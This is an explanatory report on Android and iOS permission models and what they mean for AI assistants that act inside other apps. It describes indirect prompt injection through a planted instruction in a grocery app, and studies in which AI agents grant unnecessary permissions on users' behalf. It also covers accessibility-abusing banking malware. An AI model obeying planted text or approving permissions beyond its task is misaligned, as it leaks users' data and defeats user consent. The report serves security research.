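# Mobile operating system permission models as a template for on-device AI assistants

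## How phone permissions work and what an assistant asks of them

A mobile operating system's permission model determines which of a phone's data and functions each app may use. Google's Android and Apple's iOS follow the same basic plan. An app starts out isolated from other apps, with little access to the phone. The system or the user can then grant it access to particular data and functions, such as the camera, the contacts or the user's location. This plan suits apps that each do one job. A map app, for example, needs the phone's location but not the user's email.

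AI assistants fit the permission model badly because they need to cross the boundaries it sets between apps. People want to tell an assistant to order food, move an appointment and let a friend know, which requires it to read and act inside apps made by other companies. A *system-level assistant* is an AI assistant that the operating system allows to do this, and a *target app* is an app in which it reads or acts. How much of the permission model still works for such an assistant depends on the details of the permission mechanism, so this section describes those first.

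### The sandbox

Android keeps apps apart using an old feature of Linux, the kernel (or software core) it runs on. When several people share a computer, Linux uses a user ID for each person to keep their files and programs separate. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains that Android gives each app its own user ID and runs it in its own process. If app A tries to read app B's data, or to dial the phone without permission, the kernel stops it because app A's user ID lacks the privileges.

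Later versions of Android isolated apps more strictly. In Android 5.0, SELinux, a set of mandatory rules that apps cannot loosen, separated the system from the apps but kept all third-party apps in one shared compartment. Android 9 began to give each app its own compartment. Before then, an app could make its files readable to every other app on the phone, and careless developers did so. The Android Open Source Project blames this practice for data leaks. Apps now have to share files through a channel that specifies what is shared.

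Android reuses Linux user IDs, which identify people on a shared computer, to identify apps. The kernel therefore has no separate identity for a user acting through an assistant.

### Protection levels, prompts and special access

Every Android permission has a *protection level*, which determines how an app can get that permission. Google defines a few base levels, and flags such as "privileged" add other ways to get the same permission. The examples below come from Google's reference list.

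| Protection level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The system, automatically at installation | INTERNET: open network connections |
| Dangerous | The user, in a dialog | CAMERA: use the camera |
| Signature | The system, if the app carries the same signing certificate as the software that defined the permission | BIND_ACCESSIBILITY_SERVICE: connect to an accessibility service |
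| Signature or privileged | As above, or the phone maker, for a preinstalled app | CLEAR_APP_CACHE: delete the temporary files of all apps |
| Internal, by role | The system, for the app that the user has chosen for a given job | EXECUTE_APP_ACTION: perform actions for the user inside other apps |

According to the Android Open Source Project, phone makers must use a configuration file to list every privileged permission they grant, and since Android 9 a phone with an unlisted privileged permission does not start up.

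The INTERNET permission matters more for assistants than its low protection level suggests. Nearly any app can have it, so an app that is allowed to read sensitive data can usually also send that data elsewhere without the phone asking the user first. The permission model controls access to data but puts few limits on where the data goes afterwards.

Dangerous permissions come with a *runtime prompt*, a system dialog that asks the user to allow or deny a permission when an app first needs it. The app cannot change this dialog, which stops a dishonest app from disguising its request, but the dialog also doesn't explain why the app needs the permission. Google's *Request runtime permissions* therefore advises developers to explain the request on their own screens beforehand, and to ask only once the user has started using the relevant feature. *Permissions on Android*, also from Google, gives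 the example of a messaging app that waits for the user to press the audio message button before requesting the microphone. The user's tap provides context for the request, which is missing when an assistant taps the button instead.

Permission prompts have come to offer finer choices over time. Since Android 11, the dialogs for location, microphone and camera have included "Only this time", which lets the app use the data while it is on screen and for a short while after. Someone who taps Deny twice does not see the same request from that app again. According to Google, the system also resets an app's sensitive permissions to denied if the app goes unused for a few months. For more than a decade, researchers have studied how carefully people read these dialogs.

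Users can grant some Android permissions only by flipping a switch in the system settings, not by answering a dialog. Examples in Google's *Request special permissions* include drawing over other apps and reading all of the phone's storage. An app can take the user to the settings page but cannot flip the switch.

Accessibility services follow much the same pattern. An *accessibility service* is an Android component, made for disabled users, that can read other apps' screens, tap and type. The standard example is a screen reader for blind people, which uses the *accessibility tree*, a structured description of a screen's elements and text. The user turns the screen reader on in the settings.

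Outside developers can offer accessibility services even though the table lists BIND_ACCESSIBILITY_SERVICE as a signature permission. An app that offers such a service must require this permission from whatever connects to it, and only the system holds the permission, so only the system can connect. The signature level thus protects the service from other apps. Only the user's switch in the settings and any app store rules protect other apps from the service, a weakness that banking malware has exploited for years.

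### Roles and intents

Android 10 introduced *roles*, which tie a set of permissions and privileges to a job on the phone, such as browser, dialer or home screen. The user's chosen default assistant holds the *assistant role*. The Android Open Source Project's *Android roles* describes two ways for an app to qualify. The app can offer a screen that responds when the user asks for help and receives information about the user's context, including which app was open. Or it can run an always-on voice service that recognises speech and handles the same request. The holder gets powers that other apps lack, including the EXECUTE_APP_ACTION permission from the table.

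These entry conditions concern what an assistant can do for the user, while other entries in the same list are much more restrictive. A preinstalled service in the "system UI intelligence" role, which might predict the next app a user wants, must not hold the INTERNET permission and can go online only through published open-source code. It may connect only to certain system apps, and each transfer of data to an app requires a direct action by the user, such as pressing a button.

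Android also has a role for software that streams a phone's apps to another device and replays the user's taps back into them. Its holder must show a sign while streaming and give the user a way to stop, and since Android 16 it must prevent screen reading of sensitive windows on the other device. The entry for the assistant role contains none of these requirements. An assistant without internet access or contact with other apps would presumably be of little use, but Android's designers have already written rules about data flow and visibility for powerful components that phone makers preinstall.

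Isolated apps still need to work together, and on Android they mostly do so through *intents*, which are messages that request an action from another app or the system. An intent can name the recipient, or it can describe a task and let the system find a suitable app, which is how a link in a chat opens in the user's browser. An app can often use an intent instead of requesting a permission. An app that sends text messages by itself needs a dangerous permission, and on Google's app store it may request that permission only after prompting the user to make it the default app for a core function. An app that opens the messaging app with a draft filled in needs neither the permission nor the default status, because the user presses Send. The receiving app controls which intents it accepts and can require the sender to hold a permission, though carelessly written receiving apps have caused security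 holes since Android's early years.

### The iOS version

Apple also puts each third-party app in a sandbox, then lets it use particular capabilities outside it. An *entitlement* is a statement inside an app's digital signature that the app may use a certain capability, for instance Apple Pay or the health database. The developer applies for it, Apple authorises it, and the system checks it whenever the app uses the capability. The user normally never sees it. Apple reserves many entitlements for its own software, so they work roughly like signature and privileged permissions on Android.

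Apps also need the user's consent to access personal data. iOS shows a prompt for each resource, such as contacts, photos, camera, microphone or location, when an app first tries to use it. The prompt includes a sentence from the developer explaining the request, which is a useful feature that Google's lacks. If the developer hasn't supplied one, iOS terminates the app when it tries to access the resource. For location, the user can allow access once, while using the app, or not at all, and an app that wants access at all times must get further consent.

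iOS has offered outside developers no counterpart to Android's accessibility service. An ordinary app from the App Store cannot read another app's screen and tap on it. The powers of a system-level assistant have therefore stayed with Apple's own Siri, which makes entitlements and Apple's decisions about them more important on the iPhone than anything a user can switch on.

### Limits on apps in the background

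A *background restriction* is a system limit on what an app may do while the user is not looking at it. Since Android 10, an app with no visible window generally cannot open a new screen. Google says the rule is meant to stop ads that cover the app in use, fake login pages that steal passwords, and invisible layers that catch taps meant for something else. The rule exempts the current keyboard app, apps that may draw over others, and essential parts of the system such as the incoming-call screen. iOS has never let an ordinary app bring itself to the front, but the app can send a notification, which the user may ignore.

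Android has separate rules for sensor use by *foreground services*, which are long-running tasks, such as music playback or workout tracking, that show the user a permanent notification. According to Google's *Foreground services in Android 11*, a foreground service started while its app is in the background cannot use the camera or microphone, and it needs a separate background-location permission to use location.

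An Android app that has been granted the camera permission still holds it in the background, but Google explains that the grant applies only "while the app is in use". Some services are exempt from this rule, including those started by the provider of the phone's voice interaction service. Supplying that service is one of the two ways to qualify for the assistant role, so a phone's assistant may well be able to listen when other apps cannot. On iOS, the camera generally stops when an app leaves the screen, and audio recording can continue only if the app declared background audio and had already started recording.

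Both systems also restrict idle apps. iOS suspends most apps within seconds of the user leaving them. Suspended apps stay in memory but run no code, except for declared uses such as navigation or audio and short tasks that the system schedules. Android is more permissive, but it limits network access and background work when the phone is not in use, and newer versions freeze unused apps in memory. Android 12 added hibernation for apps that the user has not opened in months, in addition to the permission reset (Google, 2021). Android Authority (2026) reported from Google's developer conference that Android 17 restricts apps that play sound or change the volume from the background.

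All these rules treat an app's presence on the screen as a sign that the user probably wants it to run. That works reasonably well for a camera app but poorly for an assistant, whose appeal is that someone can give it a task and put the phone away. The assistant must therefore either get an exemption or require the user to keep watching.

### The assistant's loop

An assistant that acts in apps works in a loop: it observes, decides and acts, then observes the result. Ji, Wu and colleagues, who study attacks on such agents, divide them in nearly the same way, into modules that understand, plan and act. A sample task shows what each step needs.

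The user asks the assistant to reorder last week's groceries and text a flatmate the delivery time. The grocery app contains a written instruction for the assistant to send the user's home address to a stranger.

To observe, the assistant has to find last week's order, which the sandbox isolates inside the grocery app. It can read the accessibility tree. It can also capture the screen, which since Android 10 has required both a signature permission and the user's consent, according to the Android Open Source Project. Or it can get the order through a connection that the app's developer built for this purpose. The first two methods also bring in whatever else is on the screen, including the delivery address and any text that a stranger managed to place there. The dedicated connection can expose less, if the developer limits what it shares.

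The assistant decides what to do by passing the user's request and its observations to a language model, a program that produces text and choices from the text it receives. The model may run on the phone or on a company's servers. If it runs on servers, the assistant needs network access. Android treats this as a normal permission, so it shows no prompt when the contents of the grocery app leave the phone.

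An assistant has the widest choice of powers when it acts for the user. For the grocery order, an accessibility service could press the buttons in the grocery app. System software could do the same with INJECT_EVENTS, an Android permission to send taps and keystrokes to any app. Android reserves this permission for system software. The grocery app could also declare a "reorder" function for the assistant to call. For the text message, the assistant could hold the permission to send texts, or it could use an intent to open the messaging app with a draft, so that the user sees the recipient before tapping send.

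Each action changes the screen, and the assistant then reads the new text and acts again. By the time it reaches the checkout, it has legitimately read the home address and gained the ability to send a message. It could therefore do what the planted text says using only the powers it needed for the errand.

### The app holds the permission, and text steers the assistant

A permission check compares an app's identity with a list of grants to determine, for example, whether the app with a given user ID may send texts. This works reasonably well for ordinary apps because the developer fixed the app's behaviour in its code before signing it, so a map app that behaved well yesterday will probably behave well today. Updates and online content make that inference less reliable but don't invalidate it.

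An assistant's behavior depends much more on what it has just read than an ordinary app's does. The same signed app, with the same permissions, may text the delivery time to the flatmate or the address to a stranger, depending on a few words on a page. In both cases, the system registers only that an assistant allowed to send texts has sent one. The user who made the request, the company that built the assistant and whoever wrote the words on the page may each have shaped that action, but the permission check identifies only the app.

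Part of the problem is what security researchers call a *confused deputy*, a program with legitimate powers that is led to use them for someone who lacks them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an Android example in which an app without location permission obtains the phone's location by exploiting the system's settings app. Every individual check passes because the settings app is allowed to know the location.

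Over several versions, Android has restricted one way that apps can lend each other powers. An app can prepare an intent for a second app to send later, and for years doing so could pass along the right to open screens from the background. For apps built for Android 14 or later, the app that sends the intent no longer lends this right unless its developer opts in. Android 15 applied the same rule to the app that prepares the intent, according to Google's documentation. This fix requires developers to make the loan explicit, which works when they can specify in advance what they mean to lend. It is harder to see how it would work for an assistant that takes instructions in ordinary language and reads the same kind of language on every screen.

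*Indirect prompt injection* is the attack that exploits this: text in a page, message or screen that an AI agent reads as an instruction although the user never gave it. The grocery text is an instance. It turns the assistant into a confused deputy, with the stranger as the party who lacks the power and the assistant as the program that has it. (Ji and colleagues use "confused deputy" more narrowly, for one AI agent that misleads another through messages, and count injection separately.)

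Their paper also defines privilege escalation in a way that shows what a permission check leaves out. Let *q* be the user's request and T(*q*) the smallest set of actions that fulfils it. An action is a privilege escalation if it is not in T(*q*). An action includes its details, so for the sample task, T(*q*) contains a text to the flatmate with the delivery time but not a text to a stranger with an address, although Android guards both with the same permission.

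But nobody has the list. Ji and colleagues call T(*q*) "oracle-defined" and grant that it is often unknown in advance. If the shop has run out of the usual milk, it is unclear whether last week's order covers a different brand, and the user, who could say, has put the phone away. The paper also assumes that an agent oversteps only when hostile input prompts it to. Real assistants can misread a page without an attacker, and ordering forty litres of milk by mistake would fall outside T(*q*) just as the message to the stranger does.

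### Five questions for each case

Phone makers, app developers, regulators and researchers have tried quite different arrangements for assistants. The same five questions apply to each arrangement, and the camera permission of an ordinary video-call app is the baseline.

1. Who holds the power? The video app holds the camera permission under its own user ID. An assistant's powers may belong to any app that the user switches on, to the one app in the assistant role, or only to software that the phone maker installs.

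2. How far does the power reach? CAMERA covers one kind of hardware. An accessibility service can cover almost every screen on the phone, and a function that a grocery app declares may cover nothing beyond reordering.

3. Who approves, and when? The user approves the camera at first use, in a dialog that the system draws. For an assistant, approval might come once at set-up, once per target app, once per task, or just before a payment or a message. More frequent approval means more interruptions, and it defeats the purpose if the user has to sit and watch.

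4. What can the target app see or refuse? The camera offers little guidance here, because no other app's data is at stake. The nearest precedent is an app that receives intents and can turn senders away. Since Android 14 an app can also learn that someone is taking a screenshot of its windows, and since Android 15 that someone is recording it, through permissions in Google's list. Both give notice. Neither tells the app whether an assistant or a person is behind the capture, or what either one wants.

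5. What record and what means of withdrawal remain? Android shows an indicator while the camera is on, keeps a log of recent use and lets the user revoke the permission at any time. Revoking an assistant's powers stops the next errand but cannot call back a message. The log is less help too. "Camera, 14:05" tells a user most of what there is to know, whereas "messaging app, 14:05" leaves out the recipient, the content and the text that prompted the assistant to write.

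## Permission prompts when a person answers and when an agent answers

A runtime prompt protects the user only if whoever answers it understands the request and is willing to refuse. Researchers tested whether people do this long before AI agents could answer prompts, and the results were poor from the start.

### How people answered

Just before installing an app, users of early versions of Android saw a list of every permission the app requested and could either accept the whole list or cancel. The list did not appear again, and there were no runtime prompts. Google did not review apps at the time, so the list was the main warning a user got about an app that collected too much.

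To find out whether the warning worked, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012, *Android Permissions*) surveyed 308 Android users recruited through ads inside apps and interviewed 25 more in person. The interviewees, who thought the study was about how people choose apps, were asked to install a coupon app on their own phones while the researchers watched what they looked at. Of the 24 people in this part of the study, 4 looked at the permissions, 10 knew about the list but skipped it, and 10 didn't know it existed. Three of those who skipped it said they used to look but had stopped. In the survey, nearly the same share of respondents (17.5%) said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

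Comprehension was worse. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, though about half of the answers included at least one correct option. Android's wording added to the confusion. It listed the permission to place phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people ticked "charge purchases to your credit card" as ticked "place phone calls". Still, a fifth of the interviewees could describe a specific time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues thought that this minority might protect other users by writing reviews.

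Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, studied what apps did with their permissions after installation. They lent 36 people phones running a modified Android that logged each request for a protected resource, and the participants used these as their main phones for a week. Apps made 27 million requests, more than 100,000 per person per day. About three quarters of the requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running, and 60% came while the screen was off.

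At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a sensitive request. Participants would have blocked 149 of 423 such requests, or 35%. In about half of these cases, they could not see how the request related to the app's function. They objected to 43% of requests from apps in the background and 29% of requests from apps on the screen.

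These results left no good answer to how often a phone should ask for permission. Apps used the sensitive permissions roughly every 20 seconds, so asking every time was impractical. Wijesekera and colleagues also objected to Apple's method of asking only the first time, because a request may make sense then, but the same grant covers later requests in quite different situations, including when the phone is lying on a table.

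Google nevertheless adopted runtime prompts in Android 6.0, later in 2015. Users could refuse one permission and keep the app, and they saw the request while doing something that might explain it. Google later added the "Only this time" option and limits on background use, which partly address the objection about changed situations. Neither study measured how people read the newer dialogs, so the figures of 17% and 35% don't directly apply to them. But runtime prompts rely even more than the old list did on the person holding the phone knowing what they were trying to do when the prompt appeared.

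### When the agent presses Allow

An agent that operates apps through the screen encounters the same dialogs. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how agents answer them when nobody is trying to trick them. The study gave 67 ordinary tasks in five Android apps (a calendar, a clock, a contacts list, a music player and Zoom) to each of four models: ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. At the third step of each task, the researchers replaced the screen with an imitation Android permission dialog. The agent received a screenshot and the text of the screen, so it could read the whole request.

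The researchers ran every task with each of four kinds of permission request, one necessary for the task and three unnecessary, for a total of 1,072 trials. To set a morning alarm, for example, the clock app needs to send notifications. It does not need the user's location to update time zones, the contacts to share alarms with friends, or the microphone to let the user stop the alarm by voice. Three outside experts checked the labels of necessary and unnecessary permissions without seeing the models' answers. They disputed only one, on whether looking up a contact requires access to the phone function.

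The table gives the share of unnecessary permissions that each model granted, followed by the share of necessary ones. The first column of results is for agents with no guidance on permissions, and the other two are for agents with added instructions.

| Model | No guidance | One-question reminder | Four-step check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69.2% / 100.0% | 22.7% / 94.0% | 0.0% / 31.8% |
| Qwen | 56.1% / 95.5% | 18.2% / 92.6% | 1.5% / 52.9% |
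| Doubao | 26.8% / 74.2% | 15.7% / 68.2% | 0.5% / 27.9% |
| GPT | 25.6% / 67.6% | 2.6% / 34.9% | 0.0% / 16.2% |

Without guidance, Gemini granted every request in the calendar and contacts apps, including microphone access for the calendar when its task was only to create an event. GPT-5 granted the fewest unnecessary permissions, but it also failed to grant about a third of the necessary ones, so its low figure partly reflects a general tendency not to grant permissions.

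Two further experiments tested what drove the agents' choice. In the first, agents working on a calendar task saw a dialog that varied only in the name of the app making the request. They pressed Allow in 26 of 32 trials when the app was named Calendar, but never when it was named PiMusic, the music player. This could look like good judgment, since a music player has no reason to interrupt a calendar task.

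The agents' choices in the second experiment are harder to excuse. The experiment kept the dialog fixed and changed only the task. In the dialog, the calendar app made a nonsensical request for the user's contacts to share playlists. The four models together granted this request in 6 of 41 trials during a music task and in 43 of 56 during a calendar task. The agents seem to have checked whether the app's name fit the task and paid little attention to the reason given. Some of Gemini's written reasoning also suggests this. In one trial it wrote, "That's a bit odd, I don't see the connection", and pressed Allow to proceed. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its choice, and the paper's conclusions rest on the counts alone.

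The simplest remedy was to have the agent check whether its current task required the permission. This helped Gemini and Qwen a lot with little downside, but it roughly halved the necessary permissions that GPT-5 granted. A four-step check, which ended with an instruction to deny anything not strictly necessary, eliminated nearly all unnecessary grants but also most of the necessary ones. Denying necessary permissions is also a failure, since an alarm app that can't send notifications won't alert the user.

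The researchers also tried giving the agents worked examples, and a prompt that cast the model as a strict verifier whose only job was to rule on the permission. In a small test on eight calendar tasks, the verifier prompt stopped every unnecessary grant but let through only 4 of 32 necessary ones. In the same test, Gemini with worked examples and Doubao with the four-step check granted every necessary permission and no unnecessary ones, but no single instruction worked for all four models.

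The experiment covered only one agent framework and five apps, and the dialogs appeared at a fixed step whether or not a real app would have asked then. Newer models may do better, including GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had released by the summer of 2026. However, the imitation dialogs gave a reason for each request, which Android's own dialogs don't, so the agents had more information than a person with an Android phone normally gets.

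Even an agent with better judgement would change what the prompt means. A permission prompt works as a safeguard because the app's developer wants the data, but the decision belongs to the user, who could be harmed if the data ends up in the wrong place. Android draws the dialog itself so that the app can't answer for the user. An agent that taps Allow removes this check even if every app follows the rules. It has been told to finish the task, the dialog is in the way, and it loses nothing if the clock app keeps access to the microphone. The phone treats the tap as the user's consent, and the grant can outlast the task by months.

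One alternative is to leave such decisions to the user. Computer Control, Android's framework for letting a preinstalled assistant operate other apps, has its own consent dialog. The protection users get from answering in person depends heavily on how often they are asked.

### Approval fatigue

The best evidence on this comes from programmers, because coding agents often ask for approval before they run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do a coding exercise, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17%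 early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had little to lose because they worked in a test environment, and people may well be more careful with their own projects. But the low stakes don't explain why refusals fell as testers saw more prompts. Another figure from Anthropic suggests that people are still willing to refuse. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before it starts work. A plan shows them what the agent is trying to do, which a single command often doesn't.

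Programmers describe themselves as more careful than the 13.6% figure would suggest. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said reading everything would defeat the point of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

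Some people stop answering permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even a careful reader could not have judged it.

Android phones today prompt users far less often than this, because a permission usually stays granted once the user allows it. But the programmers' experience is a fair guide to what would happen if an assistant asked for permission before every message, purchase or booking.

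*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) let people without a software background write standing rules, in plain language, for actions such as spending, sending and deleting. In the study, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still received prompts, and they approved most of the overreach when prompted.

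### Predicting the user's answer

If people stop reading prompts, software might learn to predict their answers. In 2015, Wijesekera and colleagues trained simple models on their participants' answers, with results clearly better than chance. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a predictor that decides which of the user's data an agent may send to which tool, such as a travel site or a calendar. The predictor would run outside the reach of the agent's language model, so the agent would no longer approve its own requests.

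Wu and colleagues first studied how people make these choices by asking 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data, with four options: always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, and never share. A quarter of the questions included data that the assistant didn't need, and every question warned that this might happen. Nobody got everything right, and people shared too much far more often than too little. When participants mistakenly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. Their willingness to share also depended on the topic, with "always share" chosen for 55.6% of requests about entertainment and 22.2% of those about finance. Within a topic, however, individuals were fairly consistent, which makes prediction possible.

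The predictor combines two methods. A language model reads the user's earlier decisions and personal details such as age range and attitude to privacy. A second program looks for other people who have made similar choices, as online shops do to recommend products. Together they matched the user's own choice 85.1% of the time. They granted 15.2% of the requests that the user would have refused and refused 14.8% of those that the user would have granted. When the researchers kept only the most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered only 25.9% of requests, so the user would have to decide the rest.

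The predictor's accuracy was 85.1%, but a program that granted everything would have scored about 69% on the same data, because people said yes that often. For a new user with no earlier decisions, the predictor scored 66.9%, slightly below that. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy only where people had a settled view. They left out every answer in which a participant had asked to decide again next time, and participants chose "always" or "never" for fewer than half of the requests on average. Accuracy also varied between users. The predictor made no wrong grants for 37.2% of users, but its accuracy averaged 69.7% for the fifth of users with the worst results.

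The evidence on fatigue makes a fairly strong case for predicting people's permission decisions. A predictor doesn't become less accurate after many requests, so one that usually matches the choices a person made while paying attention may make better decisions than the same person does when tired. It could also cut the number of prompts enough that people would read the rest.

The main argument against letting a predictor answer permission prompts is that users would notice only its wrong refusals, because those make the task fail. When it wrongly grants a permission, the task succeeds, and the user may never find out that a travel site now has their passport number. Users would therefore mostly correct refusals, which would teach the predictor to grant more. Wu and colleagues want users to be able to revoke permissions and give feedback, but neither can recover data that has already been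 shared.

The predictor also learns from choices that were often mistaken, because users in this study shared too much. Its accuracy measures only how often it agrees with them. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a predictor trained on real clicks could learn to grant requests that users approved only because they were tired of being asked. Prediction therefore seems easiest to defend for information such as hobbies and fitness goals, where people largely agree, the predictor was almost always right, and a wrong grant does little harm. For payment details it was right only 59.1% of the time, though most of its errors there were refusals. Requests for payment details or identity documents probably justify interrupting the user.

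### What one dialog can settle

A runtime prompt suits a question about one app and one resource, such as whether the clock app may use the microphone. A user can answer that question without knowing what happened earlier or what other apps are doing.

The prompt does much less to limit what an app uses the data for. An iPhone app has to state why it wants the user's contacts, but once the user agrees, the permission itself doesn't restrict the app to that reason. The prompt also doesn't control where the data may go, since nearly any Android app can use the internet without asking. With a single-purpose app, the user can guess how the data will be used and where it will go from what the app is for. This is harder with an assistant, which may need the same contacts to invite someone to dinner and later to fill in a form for a stranger's website.

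A separate difficulty is that a sequence of steps can be harmful even when each step looks fine. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks whether it may send this file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file has an ordinary name, so the request gives the user no reason to refuse.

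Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help. Each of 80 volunteers made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests, and each group of 20 saw a different prompt design. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. Showing the exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. The last design linked the relevant steps into one statement of what the action would do, and people still approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two designs could easily be chance, so most of the benefit seems to come from showing people the information rather than from linking the steps.

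Prompts like these require more effort from the user. The median decision took 33 seconds with the last design, twice as long as with the conventional prompt, and people approved slightly fewer of the harmless requests. Some research designs for agents would likewise have the user approve a purpose and a destination. Taking half a minute to decide is reasonable before a bank transfer, but few people would do it for every step of a grocery order.

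## Malware that abuses Android's accessibility service, and Google's response

Turning on an accessibility service gives an app far more power than granting any single runtime permission. An outside developer could use this interface to build an assistant without any help from the apps it controls. Criminals have used it to steal from people's bank accounts, and their malware provides a long record of what can go wrong when ordinary apps get the powers a general assistant needs.

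### What the switch allows

When a window opens, a text field comes into focus or the user taps a button, Android sends an event to every accessibility service that has registered for it. The event describes the element that changed and where it sits in the accessibility tree, so the service can read the text there. The service can then tell Android to press a button, scroll, enter text or go back to the home screen. *DVa*, a study of accessibility malware by Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), calls this an exception to Android's sandbox.

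Some disabled people need software that can read the screen or act on it for them. *Android 13's New Sideloading Restriction Makes it Harder for Malware* (Rahman, 2026) gives the examples of TalkBack, a screen reader, and Switch Access, which can press "yes" or "no" for someone with limited mobility. Developers can make their own apps easier to use, but a blind person also needs to use the system's own screens and apps whose developers never considered accessibility. A permission prompt doesn't protect someone who can't find out what it says, and a person who uses a switch instead of a finger must be able to press Deny. If Android restricted a screen reader to a list of approved apps, its user couldn't use the rest of the phone.

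This breadth means that granting accessibility access in effect grants many other permissions. An app with accessibility access but no permission to read or send text messages can still read them on the screen when the messaging app is open, and can send one by typing it and pressing Send. It can also press Allow on a runtime prompt to gain permissions that the user never chose to give. The sandbox stays intact because the messaging app opens its own files under its own user ID, and the accessibility service only reads the result off the screen.

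Before a user turns on an accessibility service, Android warns that the app will get "full control" of the device. The developer can add a note about what the service is for, but as Rahman points out, nothing guarantees that the service will do only that. The user approves once, usually just after installing the app, and that approval covers every app on the phone, including those installed later.

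### The record from FluBot to ToxicPanda

FluBot was a banking trojan, a program that poses as a harmless app to steal from bank accounts. It appeared in December 2020 and spread widely in 2021. SRLabs' *When your phone gets sick* (2021) analyses a sample the security firm received in Germany in July 2021. Victims got a text message about a parcel or a missed voicemail, installed an app that seemed to come from a company such as DHL or T-Mobile, and gave it access to accessibility features and notifications.

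FluBot obtained much of the rest by itself. It made itself the phone's default messaging app, which let it text the victim's contacts, and lifted the battery limits on its background activity. Its operators could make it turn off Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner. When a victim opened the settings page for removing the app, FluBot exited the page. It also captured logins for banking and cryptocurrency apps. Android normally leaves several of these steps to the user as a safeguard, which FluBot got past by operating the phone as the user would.

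SRLabs found few apps that tried to defend themselves. It praised Coinbase, a cryptocurrency app, for warning users when an accessibility service tried to interact with the app and asking them to shake the phone to authorise it. This works because malware that can imitate a tap still can't physically shake the phone, but shaking is also awkward for some of the disabled users whom accessibility services exist to help. SRLabs knew of no change to Android itself that would prevent the abuse while keeping the features usable.

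Xu and colleagues then examined this kind of malware on a much larger scale, using 9,850 samples that request accessibility access. The samples dated from August to December 2022 and came from VirusTotal, a shared malware collection. Such malware often shows its behavior only when a bank app it targets is on the phone, so the researchers built a tool, DVa, that made test phones appear to contain about 37,000 popular apps. They recorded which of these apps the malware reacted to and what it could do in them.

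DVa identified 215 targeted apps. Banking apps were the most common targets, with 3,579 malware samples from 55 families, followed by cryptocurrency apps, with 1,130 samples from 23 families. The malware had an average of 13.9 abuse routines for each targeted app, each a sequence of actions fitted to that app's screens. Malware developers had done a lot of work to automate other companies' apps without those companies' cooperation.

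Industry reports had already linked Cerberus, a well-known trojan, to the theft of logins from 89 apps. DVa found 12 further targets, including the mobile banking app Chime. There, Cerberus could use these routines to open the transfer page, fill in a recipient and an amount, and send the money. A user might ask an assistant to do nearly the same thing, but with Cerberus the criminal chooses the recipient.

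Xu and colleagues also found six ways in which malware used accessibility access to stay on the phone. The most common, used by 92% of the malware, was to stop the user from taking back permissions. They report that some malware could still evade both Android's latest security patch at the time and the best published academic defence.

These numbers describe what malware does once someone has turned it on. They do not show how often that happens, because the researchers started from a collection of suspicious files rather than a sample of phones. DVa found a specific target in only 4,291 of the 9,850 samples. The others may still be harmful, since DVa did not count general behaviour such as recording everything the user types.

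The latest reports suggest that the basic method still works. ThreatFabric's *New TrickMo Variant* (2026) describes a version of the TrickMo trojan the security firm first identified in January and February 2026. Its operators targeted users of banking and wallet apps in France, Italy and Austria. TrickMo also targets authenticator apps, which produce the codes many people use as a second check when logging in.

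Once a victim grants accessibility access, TrickMo's operator can watch the screen live and control the phone remotely. TrickMo can also capture typed text, intercept messages and hide notifications that carry one-time passwords. ThreatFabric found that these abilities had changed little since the previous version. The developers had instead worked on making the malware harder to detect and disrupt, and on using infected phones to relay internet traffic. They apparently saw no need for another way to control the phone besides accessibility access.

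ToxicPanda 2.0 targets 349 banking, payment and cryptocurrency apps in 16 countries and accepts 167 remote commands, according to an August announcement by Zimperium (2026), the mobile security company that discovered the trojan. The first version targeted 16 banking apps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Updated ToxicPanda Variant Targets 140+ Banking and Crypto Apps*, which lists Pakistan, South Africa, Mexico, Nigeria and India as the countries with the most targeted institutions. The new version can also steal PINs from about 140 apps and the phone's unlock code.

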